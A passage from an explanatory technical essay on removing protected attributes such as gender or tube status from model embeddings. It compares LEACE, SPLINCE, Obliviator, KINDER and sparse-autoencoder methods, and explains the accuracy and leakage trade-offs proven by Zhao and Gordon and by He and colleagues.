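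LEACE ignores the task label. Holstege and colleagues tried to protect the task directly with SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version). It adds a second condition to LEACE's, that the covariance between each number in the embedding and the task label must stay the same, and finds the smallest edit that satisfies both.

Suppose the covariances with the task label in the toy representation are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. LEACE turns the representation into (x₂, x₂), so both covariances become 0.1. SPLINCE turns it into (3x₂, x₂), which keeps them at 0.3 and 0.1, but the mean squared change is 5, more than with LEACE or even plain deletion. SPLINCE also needs task labels, and it has no solution if the attribute and the task point in the same direction.

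In this example, plain deletion gives (0, x₂), LEACE gives (x₂, x₂) and SPLINCE gives (3x₂, x₂), so all three retain only x₂, and SPLINCE recovers no information. A linear classifier trained on any of them can make the same predictions, using different weights. Holstege and colleagues prove this for all edits that delete the same directions, provided the developer refits the classifier without a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE can help when the developer keeps the old final layer, which was trained on embeddings with the old covariances. It can also help when the developer refits with such a penalty, because useful numbers that stay large need only small weights.

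Their experiments concentrate on these two cases. With a penalty, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE on biographies and toxic comments when the task was strongly associated with the erased attribute. They also edited language models without refitting them, aiming to stop the models from associating "plumber" with men while still using the factual information in a word like "waitress". In Llama 2 7B before the edit, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79. For the factual score, the factor was 15.71 before the edit, 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore preserved the factual link better, but made it stronger than it was originally.

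Holstege and colleagues picked 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, so that smiling and wearing glasses usually went together. They then used SPLINCE to erase information about smiling from the raw pixels while preserving information about glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. This is what the method should do, but the demonstration does not show how well SPLINCE works on a vision network's representations.

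### What equal averages leave behind

Linear guardedness requires only that the groups have the same average representation. Suppose a representation is a single number x, which is −1 or +1 with equal chance in group A and always 0 in group B. Both groups average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But |x| identifies the group exactly, because it is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B.

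A linear score can also do better than guessing here. The rule "answer A if x is above 0.5" is right for all of group B and half of group A, or 75% of people if the groups are equally large. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose a predictor should output 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The prediction 0.5 + 0.5x is perfect for people at +1 but completely wrong for people at −1, which raises the error to 0.375. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the threshold rule still beats guessing.

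The same example shows that linear guardedness guarantees only a limited kind of fairness. Belrose and colleagues prove that under linear guardedness, every linear score has the same average in each group, which they describe as statistical parity. But decisions usually depend on a cutoff. A hospital that treated everyone with x above 0.5 would treat half of group A and nobody in group B.

A guarantee about accuracy would be more useful. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that if the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can predict the group correctly more than 51% of the time, then any linear yes-or-no classifier gives the groups shares of "yes" that differ by at most 2 percentage points.

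With more than two possible answers, even a linear classifier can leak the attribute. Suppose group A's representations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0). A classifier with four labels could compute the scores

x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂

and choose the label with the highest score. Each score has the same average in both groups, but the highest one identifies the corner, and the corner identifies the group. The leak arises in the last step, because picking the highest of several scores is not a linear operation.

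To test this, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used another linear method to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. They then trained a classifier to sort the biographies under arbitrary labels chosen to reveal as much about gender as possible. With four to eight labels, the classifier recovered gender almost completely. This is a worst case, because no developer trains a classifier for that purpose. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two real professions leaked much less. But a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet labels could leak an attribute in many more ways than one with eight.

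The guarantee also applies only to the data that the developer used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on those data gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is no evidence about new photographs. The paper also reports that, after LEACE, attributes in CelebA photographs remained detectable among people with the same task label in all four vision models tested. It links this to a provable conflict between erasure and any task associated with the attribute.

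### Measuring every kind of dependence

To hide an attribute from nonlinear probes as well, a method needs a measure that captures more than the average representation of each group. In the earlier example with values −1, 0 and +1, x has no covariance with the group, but x² does, because it averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B. Most recent work uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which takes a large family of smooth functions of the representation and sums their squared covariances with the attribute. With a suitable choice of family, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, in which case no probe can do better than guessing.

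Nobody has to list the functions, because it is enough to compare pairs of people. A common formula for the similarity of two values is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2),

which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two equally large groups, HSIC is proportional to the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them. In group A, two random people have the same value half the time (similarity 1) and are 2 apart otherwise (similarity 0.14), for an average of 0.57. In group B everyone is identical, so the average is 1. The average within the groups is therefore 0.78, while people from different groups are always 1 apart and have a similarity of 0.61. HSIC is clearly above zero, although the group averages are equal.

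Researchers estimate HSIC from a limited sample, and the estimate is reliable only if the dependence between the representation and the attribute is reasonably smooth. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can guard against every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical test would find it. A trained network is unlikely to encrypt gender, but a low HSIC estimate still can't fully guarantee that the attribute is gone.

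### Nonlinear erasers tested on text

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC both to erase and to preserve. Their method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with the attribute falls, while their HSIC with the original representations stays high. If task labels are available, the training also keeps the HSIC with those labels high.
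2. Find functions of the new representations that relate strongly to the originals and the task but have no measurable relationship with the attribute. Use these functions as the input for the next round.

Obliviator removes the attribute in small rounds, which gives it more chances to preserve useful information than removing everything at once. To check each round, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear probes and reported the most successful one. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task, Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy to roughly chance on all three text datasets, while the best competing method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. With an unmodified BERT and no task labels, the best competitors left it 8 to 12 points above chance.

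When the researchers used task labels, erasing race from tweets barely affected predictions of the tweets' mood. Without task labels, erasure hurt predictions more, and the effect grew as race and mood became more strongly associated in the sample.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve information in a different way. They train an encoder that turns a representation x into an erased version z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from z and the attribute. The training loss is

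average squared error of the rebuilt x + λ · HSIC(z, attribute),

where λ sets how strongly to erase. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z doesn't need to contain it, but z does need to contain everything else that is required to rebuild x.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, then z retains all the information that is not about the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation. That is false for gender and profession, and it would be false for most photographs of people. They acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, but in a simulation, small departures from it did little harm.

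They compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies, using representations from four language models. Their method had no access to profession labels. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without these labels.

| Language model | Accuracy of predicting gender | Accuracy on profession, Simai and colleagues | Accuracy on profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
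| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

For BERT, 56% is roughly chance. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted profession with 80.9% accuracy from unaltered BERT representations and 75.2% after INLP, which protects only against linear probes. If the setups are comparable, the newer method gives much broader protection for about the same loss of accuracy. The LLaMA row looks best on profession, but a probe could still predict gender noticeably better than chance at that setting.

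These are the strongest results for nonlinear erasure so far, but both studies used only text. A biography can often describe someone's job with few cues to their gender. In the COCO photographs, cues to gender were almost everywhere, so removing them may also remove more useful information.

### KINDER and the evidence from images

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) tested nonlinear erasure on images as well as text and tables. The method passes the representation through many cosine functions with random weights and shifts. It then averages the resulting numbers within each group, deletes the directions in which those averages differ and sends what remains to the classifier.

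The cosines let a linear deletion remove a nonlinear pattern. In the example where x is −1 or +1 in group A and 0 in group B, cos(x) is 0.54 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B. The two groups have the same average x but different average cos(x), so KINDER can find and delete the difference.

This protects less than full independence would. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier methods that map a representation into a new space and delete directions there, because a nonlinear probe can still find patterns in that space. The same objection seems to apply to the basic version of KINDER. Extended versions also match the groups' spread and further statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the statistics the developer chooses to match, although they prove full independence under stronger assumptions.

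They compared several methods on CelebA representations from the vision model I-JEPA and on CLIP representations of FairVLMed, a collection of eye scans with medical notes. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and a smaller gap means more equal results.

| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gender gap | CelebA age gap | FairVLMed accuracy | FairVLMed gender gap | FairVLMed race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
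| No erasure | 91.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 73.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| INLP | 85.7 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 70.5 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| LEACE | 90.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 69.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| KINDER | 92.2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 71.6 | 1.6 | 5.7 |

The linear methods did poorly. INLP halved the gender gap on CelebA but tripled the age gap and lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. On the eye scans, both INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy and widened the gaps in the table. KINDER narrowed every gap, though only slightly on CelebA, and lowered accuracy on the eye scans by 2 points.

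On FairSeg, where a network outlines structures in eye scans, KINDER raised the overlap with the correct outlines from 81.4% to 83.7% overall, and from 67.5% to 78.2% for the worst-served combination of race, gender and ethnicity. LEACE did almost as well, reaching 83.5% and 76.6%. Every erasure method in this comparison improved the overall result, even INLP, so part of the gain may come from something other than removing the attributes.

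KINDER may also have had an advantage in the image tests. Mogharabin and colleagues describe their two text datasets as the tests of editing a finished model. For images, they seem to have trained the network with KINDER inside it, which lets the network adapt. Training together made a large difference on hospital records, where accuracy was 92.0% with the classifier trained alongside KINDER but 80.6% with a new linear one in its place.

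KINDER did well on text when used to edit a finished model, but it was not best on every measure. On the biographies, it reduced the largest gap between men and women in any profession from 47.3 to 41.5 points, while LEACE reduced it to 45.2. LEACE was slightly better on the typical gap across professions (14.5 points, against 15.2 for KINDER).

The image results measure accuracy and fairness gaps, which can improve even if the representation still contains the attribute, as happened with LAFTR. To check whether KINDER has removed gender from a set of photographs, a developer would have to train new nonlinear probes on the edited representations and test them on people whose photographs were not used to compute the edit.

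## Why complete removal costs accuracy or leaves a trace

Suppose a method passed that test, so that no probe of any kind could distinguish men from women in the edited representations. Premise 4 of the argument for removal is that the model would lose little accuracy. The size of the loss depends mainly on how strongly the attribute is associated with the label. If the association is strong, some loss is unavoidable, because hiding the attribute completely also hides some of the information the model needs for its task.

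### Equal predictions for unequal groups

Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have an illness, and that a model's predictions are independent of group. The model then flags the same share of each group. Call this share p. If p is 20%, at least 10% of the people in group A must be ill without a flag, and at least 10% of those in group B must have a flag without being ill. In general,

error in A + error in B ≥ |0.30 − p| + |p − 0.10| ≥ 0.20.

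Choosing another p between 10% and 30% only shifts errors from one group to the other. At 10%, the model can classify group B perfectly but misses two thirds of the illness cases in group A. At 30%, it can classify group A perfectly but raises a false alarm for 20% of group B. Whatever p is, at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version. If predictions are independent of group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group with the positive label). This is because independence makes the share of positive predictions the same in both groups, and within a group that share can differ from the base rate only through errors. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the result applies to masked photographs,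 adversarial training and erased embeddings.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, however small one of them is. If group B makes up 5% of the patients and the model flags 30% of all patients, it can raise false alarms for a fifth of group B and still have an overall error rate of 1%. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may therefore conclude that removal did little harm.

Predictions are rarely exactly independent of group in practice. If some gap remains between the shares of positive predictions, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained a network with an adversary that tried to predict gender, and varied the adversary's weight:

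| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's and women's errors added | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

Errors rise as the gap shrinks, but Zhao and Gordon's theorem does not explain the rise, although they present these results as confirming their theory. With exact independence, the theorem requires the errors to add up to at least 19.7%, and the ordinary network's errors already added up to 27.5%. The table is more useful as a measure of how much accuracy an imperfect model loses through removal. Closing most of the gap raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points.

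They also proved that removing group differences from the representations leads to similar error rates across groups if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. The census data apparently don't meet these conditions, because the difference between men's and women's error rates only fell from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one.

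The bound applies only to independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring equal error rates does not rule out a perfect predictor, even when base rates differ. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore has no reason to accept this loss of accuracy.

### When the attribute gives away the label

In some datasets the attribute almost determines the label. Annotators of CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces, recorded heavy makeup for 66% of the women and 0.3% of the men. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that removal has less and less room to work as the association gets stronger. Their bound is

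I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The mutual information I(Z;Y) measures how much information the representation Z contains about the label Y, and I(Z;A) measures the same for the attribute A. H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains about the label once the attribute is known. Z contains at least as much information about the label and the attribute together as about the label alone. This joint information equals I(Z;A) plus the information Z adds about the label when the attribute is already known, and that added information cannot exceed H(Y|A). Therefore, I(Z;Y) is at most I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

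If removal succeeds completely, I(Z;A) is zero, and the representation Z can hold at most H(Y|A) bits of information about the label Y. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are women, half have a certain label, and gender matches the label 90% of the time. A perfect classifier needs one bit of information about the label per person, but a representation with no information about gender can hold at most 0.47 bits. If gender matches the label 99% of the time, the limit is 0.08 bits.

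For a yes-or-no label, Zhao and Gordon's bound is stricter. The base rates in the 90% example are 90% and 10%, so the two error rates add up to at least 80%. A model whose predictions are independent of gender is therefore right at most 60% of the time. The information bound is still useful because it also covers labels with many possible values.

For example, Li and colleagues gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour in the training pictures, with some random variation, and then tested networks on digits in random colours. Without that variation, every seven would have the same colour and no other digit would have it. A network that recognised sevens purely by their shape would still "encode" colour in these data, because a probe could infer the colour from the shape. A method that removes everything predictive of colour must therefore also remove the shape.

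Earlier studies had tested removal methods only where the colours varied a fair amount (a variance of 0.02 to 0.05), and the methods seemed to work well there. Li and colleagues tested variances down to zero, with 15 training runs at each level. As the variance fell, each of the four methods they tested stopped being significantly better than ordinary training, the least robust at 0.012 and the most robust at 0.002. With no variation, all four performed close to chance.

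Li and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of people. In the CelebA dataset, 24% of the women and 2% of the men have blond hair. They deleted every blond man and every woman who was not blond from the training pictures, which left 89,754 faces in which sex determined the label "blond". They then tested networks on 720 faces, with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of sex and hair color. An ordinary network was right 66.1% of the time overall, but only 33.9% of the time on the blond men and the women who were not blond. None of the six removal methods did better on those faces, where they scored between 29.1% and 33.9%.

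The six methods also removed almost no information about sex. On the scale the researchers used, 0 means the representation reveals nothing about sex, and 0.57 means it reveals sex completely. The ordinary network scored 0.57, and the six methods scored 0.55 to 0.57. Keeping some accuracy on the training data requires keeping some information about sex, and the networks kept nearly all of it. The methods began to work only when the researchers put enough of the deleted pictures back.

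More data can help if the label and the attribute are not closely correlated in it. *SABAF* (2023), an extended version of the study, added other faces, either photographs or computer-generated ones, with labels for sex but not for hair colour. It used these to train a filter that makes the signs of sex in a picture of a face neutral while keeping the picture similar, and then trained the hair classifier on filtered pictures. Accuracy on the blond men and the women who were not blond rose to 47% or 48%, compared with 32% for the same method without the extra faces. This is still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the score for sex fell only to between 0.45 and 0.47.

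The loss of useful information seems to grow gradually as the association goes from none to perfect. In the simulation by Simai and colleagues, the useful information that survived erasure fell steadily as the association strengthened, while probes stayed at chance level throughout.

### Hidden overall but visible within a diagnosis

A hospital that wants to help others build a detector for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) might share embeddings of its chest X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. Some patients have a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Having a tube is not a protected attribute like race, but it reveals private medical history, so the hospital might want to erase that information from the embeddings. A study by He and colleagues used this case to show that erasing an attribute overall can be the wrong goal.

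Someone who receives the embeddings can learn about the tube in two ways. The diagnosis is a strong hint, since 88% of the X-rays with a tube also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The hospital has to accept this, because the embeddings are supposed to reveal the diagnosis. The embeddings may also reveal which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube, for instance because the tube is visible in the image. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, though "within-label leakage" is a plainer name. Overall leakage combines both kinds of hint.

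They proved that if the attribute and the label are associated, no useful score can be free of both overall and within-label leakage. Take any score computed from the embeddings and any cutoff. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, and π₀ the same share among patients without a tube. Suppose there is no within-label leakage, so that tube status makes no difference to the score among patients with the same diagnosis. Let h₁ be the share of patients with a pneumothorax who score above the cutoff, and h₀ the share of the others. Then

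share above the cutoff, with a tube = h₀ + π₁(h₁ − h₀),

share above the cutoff, without a tube = h₀ + π₀(h₁ − h₀).

If there is no overall leakage either, these two shares are equal, so (π₁ − π₀)(h₁ − h₀) = 0. In the X-rays, π₁ − π₀ is 0.77, so h₁ must equal h₀. This holds for every cutoff, so the score has the same distribution for patients with and without a pneumothorax and cannot help diagnose anyone. For the same reason, no useful model can satisfy both independence and separation when base rates differ.

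When the attribute and the label are not associated, the proof no longer applies, but hiding the attribute overall still doesn't guarantee that it is hidden among examples with the same label. Suppose the label and the attribute are independent coin tosses, and the representation is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (their XOR). The representation alone doesn't help predict the attribute, which is equally likely to be heads or tails whether the representation is 0 or 1. But anyone who also knows the label can work out the attribute with certainty.

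A version of the theorem covers linear methods such as LEACE, which give the groups equal average embeddings. Let c be the covariance between the embedding and tube status. It always splits into three parts:

c = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of patients with a pneumothorax, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark patients without and with the condition. The covariances between embedding and tube status are c₀ and c₁, the shares of patients with a tube are ρ₀ and ρ₁, and the average embeddings are μ₀ and μ₁. LEACE makes c zero. Tubes are much more common among patients with a pneumothorax, so ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. The averages μ₁ and μ₀ must also differ if a linear classifier is still to detect the condition from them. The last term is then not zero, so the first two must cancel it, and c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. The average embeddings of patients with and without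 a tube therefore still differ within at least one diagnosis. SPLINCE, the variant that protects the task, has the same problem because it is designed to preserve the difference between μ₁ and μ₀.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that, when there is real uncertainty about the labels, any representation useful for its task must also leak information about other attributes. A hospital can try to hide one chosen attribute, but it can't share useful embeddings that reveal only a diagnosis.

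### What erasure did to the X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on other chest X-rays. They computed each edit from one set of patients, trained probes for tube status on a second set, and tested everything on a third. Besides LEACE, they tried a new version that targets within-label leakage. All figures are AUCs:

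| What the probe predicts | Unaltered | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear probe much less accurate and still left a good deal of within-label leakage. A simple calculation shows why accuracy fell. Suppose a linear score averages 0 for patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, and 1 for those with a pneumothorax but no tube. Since 11% of the patients without a tube have a pneumothorax, their average score is 0.11. LEACE requires the same average among patients with a tube, 88% of whom have a pneumothorax. If a pneumothorax still raises the score by 1, patients with a tube but no pneumothorax must average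 −0.77. Those with both then average only 0.23, not far above patients with neither.

The real embeddings behaved roughly this way. The linear probe's AUC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from X-rays with neither finding fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. Some of the original 0.95 probably came from using the tube as a shortcut, and losing that shortcut does little harm. But the AUC for untreated pneumothoraces, which doctors most need the model to find, also fell, from 0.89 to 0.81.

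The small neural network lost very little, so the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that a weighted sum could not use. The same was true of the tube. Within each diagnosis, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of only 0.606 after LEACE, while the better of the linear and neural probes reached 0.771. LEACE therefore mostly hurt people using linear classifiers for diagnosis, while anyone who trained a slightly larger model could still detect the tube.

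Among patients with the same diagnosis, task-conditional LEACE deletes the directions in which those with a tube differ from those without. There are at most two directions, one for each diagnosis. The method keeps the difference that exists only because tubes and pneumothorax tend to occur together. Computing the edit requires tube and diagnosis labels for a sample of patients, but applying it to new X-rays requires no labels. Task-conditional LEACE avoided 76% of the linear probe's performance loss, with about the same within-label leakage as LEACE.

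That is a better trade-off, although the tube can still be detected. Some of the remaining leakage arises because the researchers computed the edit from other patients' embeddings. When they computed it from the embeddings being shared, a linear probe could no longer detect the tube within either diagnosis, but a neural probe still had an AUC of 0.655. He et al. do not offer a nonlinear version of the edit. Their medical evidence comes from one label-attribute pair, and only about 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the figures for that group are imprecise.

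DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, gave similar results. After LEACE, a neural probe's AUC within each diagnosis was 0.723 for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP. The task-conditional version again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss.

Developers who know everyone's group can use the smaller edit, which shifts each group until the averages match, but this made the leakage worse. On the BiomedCLIP embeddings, it raised a neural probe's AUC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis from 0.803 to 0.946. The shift removes the overall difference between the groups, including the part due to the diagnosis, so patients with the same diagnosis but in different groups end up further apart than before.

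### Why the usual checks passed

After LEACE, the embeddings would have passed two common checks. The first trains a linear probe for the tube on the data used to compute the edit and confirms that its AUC is 0.5, which LEACE guarantees in advance. The second compares a probe with a prediction from the diagnosis alone. Ranking patients by diagnosis predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886, while the best probe on the erased embeddings reached only 0.804, so the embeddings seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

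That conclusion is wrong because the AUC compares pairs of one patient with a tube and one without, and in about 80% of those pairs the two patients have different diagnoses. LEACE disrupts those comparisons, which lowers the overall AUC a lot. A probe can rank the remaining pairs, which share a diagnosis, well and still have an unimpressive overall AUC. An AUC below 0.886 therefore doesn't rule out that the embeddings reveal more than the diagnosis does, although one above it would prove that they do.

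The comparison of model leakage with dataset leakage in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* has the same weakness. A model can leak no more about gender than the correct labels do and still distinguish men from women who have the same labels.

An overall check can also favour the wrong method. Task-conditional LEACE scores worse on it than plain LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), even though the two leak about equally within each diagnosis and the task-conditional version is far more useful. He et al. recommend testing neural probes separately within each label, because an average over labels could also hide a problem.

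They then repeated the experiment on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one attribute as the task and the other as the secret, with 161,840 photographs and four general-purpose vision models. After LEACE, linear probes tested on new people had an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but neural probes reached 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE left 91% to 97% of the within-label leakage in place. Attributes such as big lips or a receding hairline are not especially sensitive, but the method would treat race or gender the same way.

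### When the cost is small or worth paying

Premise 4 can be true when the label and the attribute are only weakly related. If the base rates are equal, Zhao and Gordon's minimum is zero, and the conflict between overall and within-label hiding disappears. In the CelebA experiment, LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average through comparisons between people who differed in the secret attribute. Over 90% of that loss came from the third of label-attribute pairs with the strongest associations. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in those pairs but gave no improvement in the others, and its average advantage over all 85 pairs did not pass the researchers' preset significance test.

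A developer can estimate the loss of accuracy before erasing anything. He and colleagues derived a formula that uses only the strength of the association and the accuracy of a linear probe within each group. Its predictions for the CelebA pairs were off by about 0.003 on average. For the X-rays, it somewhat overestimated the loss.

All of these results measure performance against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose that 30% of both groups are ill, but doctors have missed two thirds of the cases in group B, so the records show 30% and 10%. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, the two groups' error rates must then sum to at least 0.20 for any model that satisfies independence. A model that flagged exactly the people who are ill would satisfy independence and make no real mistakes. Measured against the records, it would have an error rate of 20% in group B, but all of those apparent errors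 would be patients whom doctors had missed.

Independence can also be worth a loss of accuracy when the labels are correct. *Classification* notes that some people favour it because they believe all groups have an equal claim to a benefit, in which case lower accuracy is no objection. But the same chapter gives the example of medication whose proper use sometimes differs by race because of underlying causes. Forcing prescriptions to be unrelated to race could then harm patients.

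A developer cannot tell from the records alone which situation they are in. Recorded illness rates of 30% in group A and 10% in group B look the same whether group B is healthier or its doctors are less careful. Finding out requires other evidence, such as a second examination of patients recorded as healthy. *Classification* suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, the right response may be to stop using a trained model for the decision.

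## Switching off single features, and the shortcuts that take their place

Erasing an attribute from an embedding often removes useful information too. A developer could be more precise by finding the parts of a network that respond to gender or race and switching off only those, which would also show exactly what the edit removed. This can work only if the network stores these features separately and can't use other cues in their place.

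### Neurons with labels

A neuron is a unit in a network layer that computes one number for each region of a picture. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes neurons in plain English. For each neuron, it collects the 15 pictures that produce the largest numbers, marks the regions responsible, and searches for a phrase that fits those regions unusually well.

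The researchers used MILAN to examine 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They found 142 neurons that responded to faces in unblurred pictures, a third fewer than the 213 in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Several of the remaining neurons still responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

Researchers also tried deleting neurons from a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Half of the training pictures had the correct label written in the corner. On test pictures with random labels in the corner, the network's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN linked 300 of the 1,024 neurons it examined to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 points, less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. Gender should be harder to delete from a network, because signs of it aren't confined to one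 corner of a photograph.

### Splitting an embedding into units

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. One that MILAN examined responded to both dog faces and cupcakes. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate such mixtures. A developer trains it on embeddings from a frozen model and then uses it in four steps:

1. Encode the embedding as a much longer list of numbers, called units, nearly all of which are zero for any one picture.
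2. Label the units by checking which pictures activate them.
3. Suppress the units linked to the protected attribute, usually by setting them to zero.
4. Decode the remaining units into a new embedding.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where v is the original embedding, v̂ the decoded one, the z's are the units, and λ sets how strongly to favour silent units. With only a few units active at a time, each one should come to represent something that recurs across pictures, such as glasses or a beard.

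To decode, the autoencoder multiplies each active unit by a direction of its own and adds up the results. Suppose a photograph of a woman with glasses activates a "woman" unit at 3, with direction (1, 0, 2), and a "glasses" unit at 2, with direction (0, 1, 1). The decoded embedding is

3 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 2, 8).

With the "woman" unit at zero it becomes (0, 2, 2), which keeps the glasses.

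A "woman" unit may not be the only one that carries information about gender. The training formula doesn't refer to gender, so the autoencoder may also have units for long hair, lipstick and earrings, and a probe could combine these to predict gender after the "woman" unit is switched off.

### DebiasLens

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. Its method, DebiasLens, trains the autoencoder on faces without group labels and uses labels only to choose which units to suppress. In the main experiments, a unit was a candidate for "female" if it was active for at least 90% of the women but fewer than 90% of the men. DebiasLens then suppressed the most active candidate for each group.

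This rule can miss units that predict gender well and select ones that predict it poorly. It would exclude an "earrings" unit that is active for 60% of women and 5% of men, but include a unit that is active for 95% of women and 85% of men.

Decoding also loses other information, so An and colleagues mix the result with the original embedding, usually 60% decoded and 40% original. In the example with the glasses, this gives

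0.6 × (0, 2, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 2, 8) = (1.2, 2, 4.4),

which still contains 40% of what the "woman" unit contributed. A linear probe could therefore still detect it.

They tested the method by using captions that do not mention gender to search a gender-balanced collection of faces, then looking at the top 1,000 matches. Max Skew is the skew of the most over-represented group, multiplied here by 100. A score of 33.5 means roughly 70% of the matches are one gender.

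| Captions about | Unedited CLIP | Picture embeddings edited | Caption embeddings edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 21.9 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| Occupations | 33.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 |
| Activities | 19.8 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Stereotypes | 32.5 | 18.3 | 8.1 |

Editing the captions reduced the favoured gender's share for occupations to about 59%. BendVLM, an earlier method that adjusts each caption separately without an autoencoder, did better on occupations (10.2) and activities (9.8). On a larger version of CLIP, editing the captions raised the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.9.

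A control experiment by An and colleagues casts doubt on the role of the gender units. The gender skew was 14.1 when they suppressed randomly chosen units in the picture embeddings and 13.9 when they suppressed the gender units. The unedited model scored about 19 to 22 in comparable tests, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come simply from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder. The choice of units mattered more for age, where the skew was 83.2 with the age units suppressed and 95.8 with random ones, and for race, where it was 55.8 with the race units suppressed and 61.0 with random ones.

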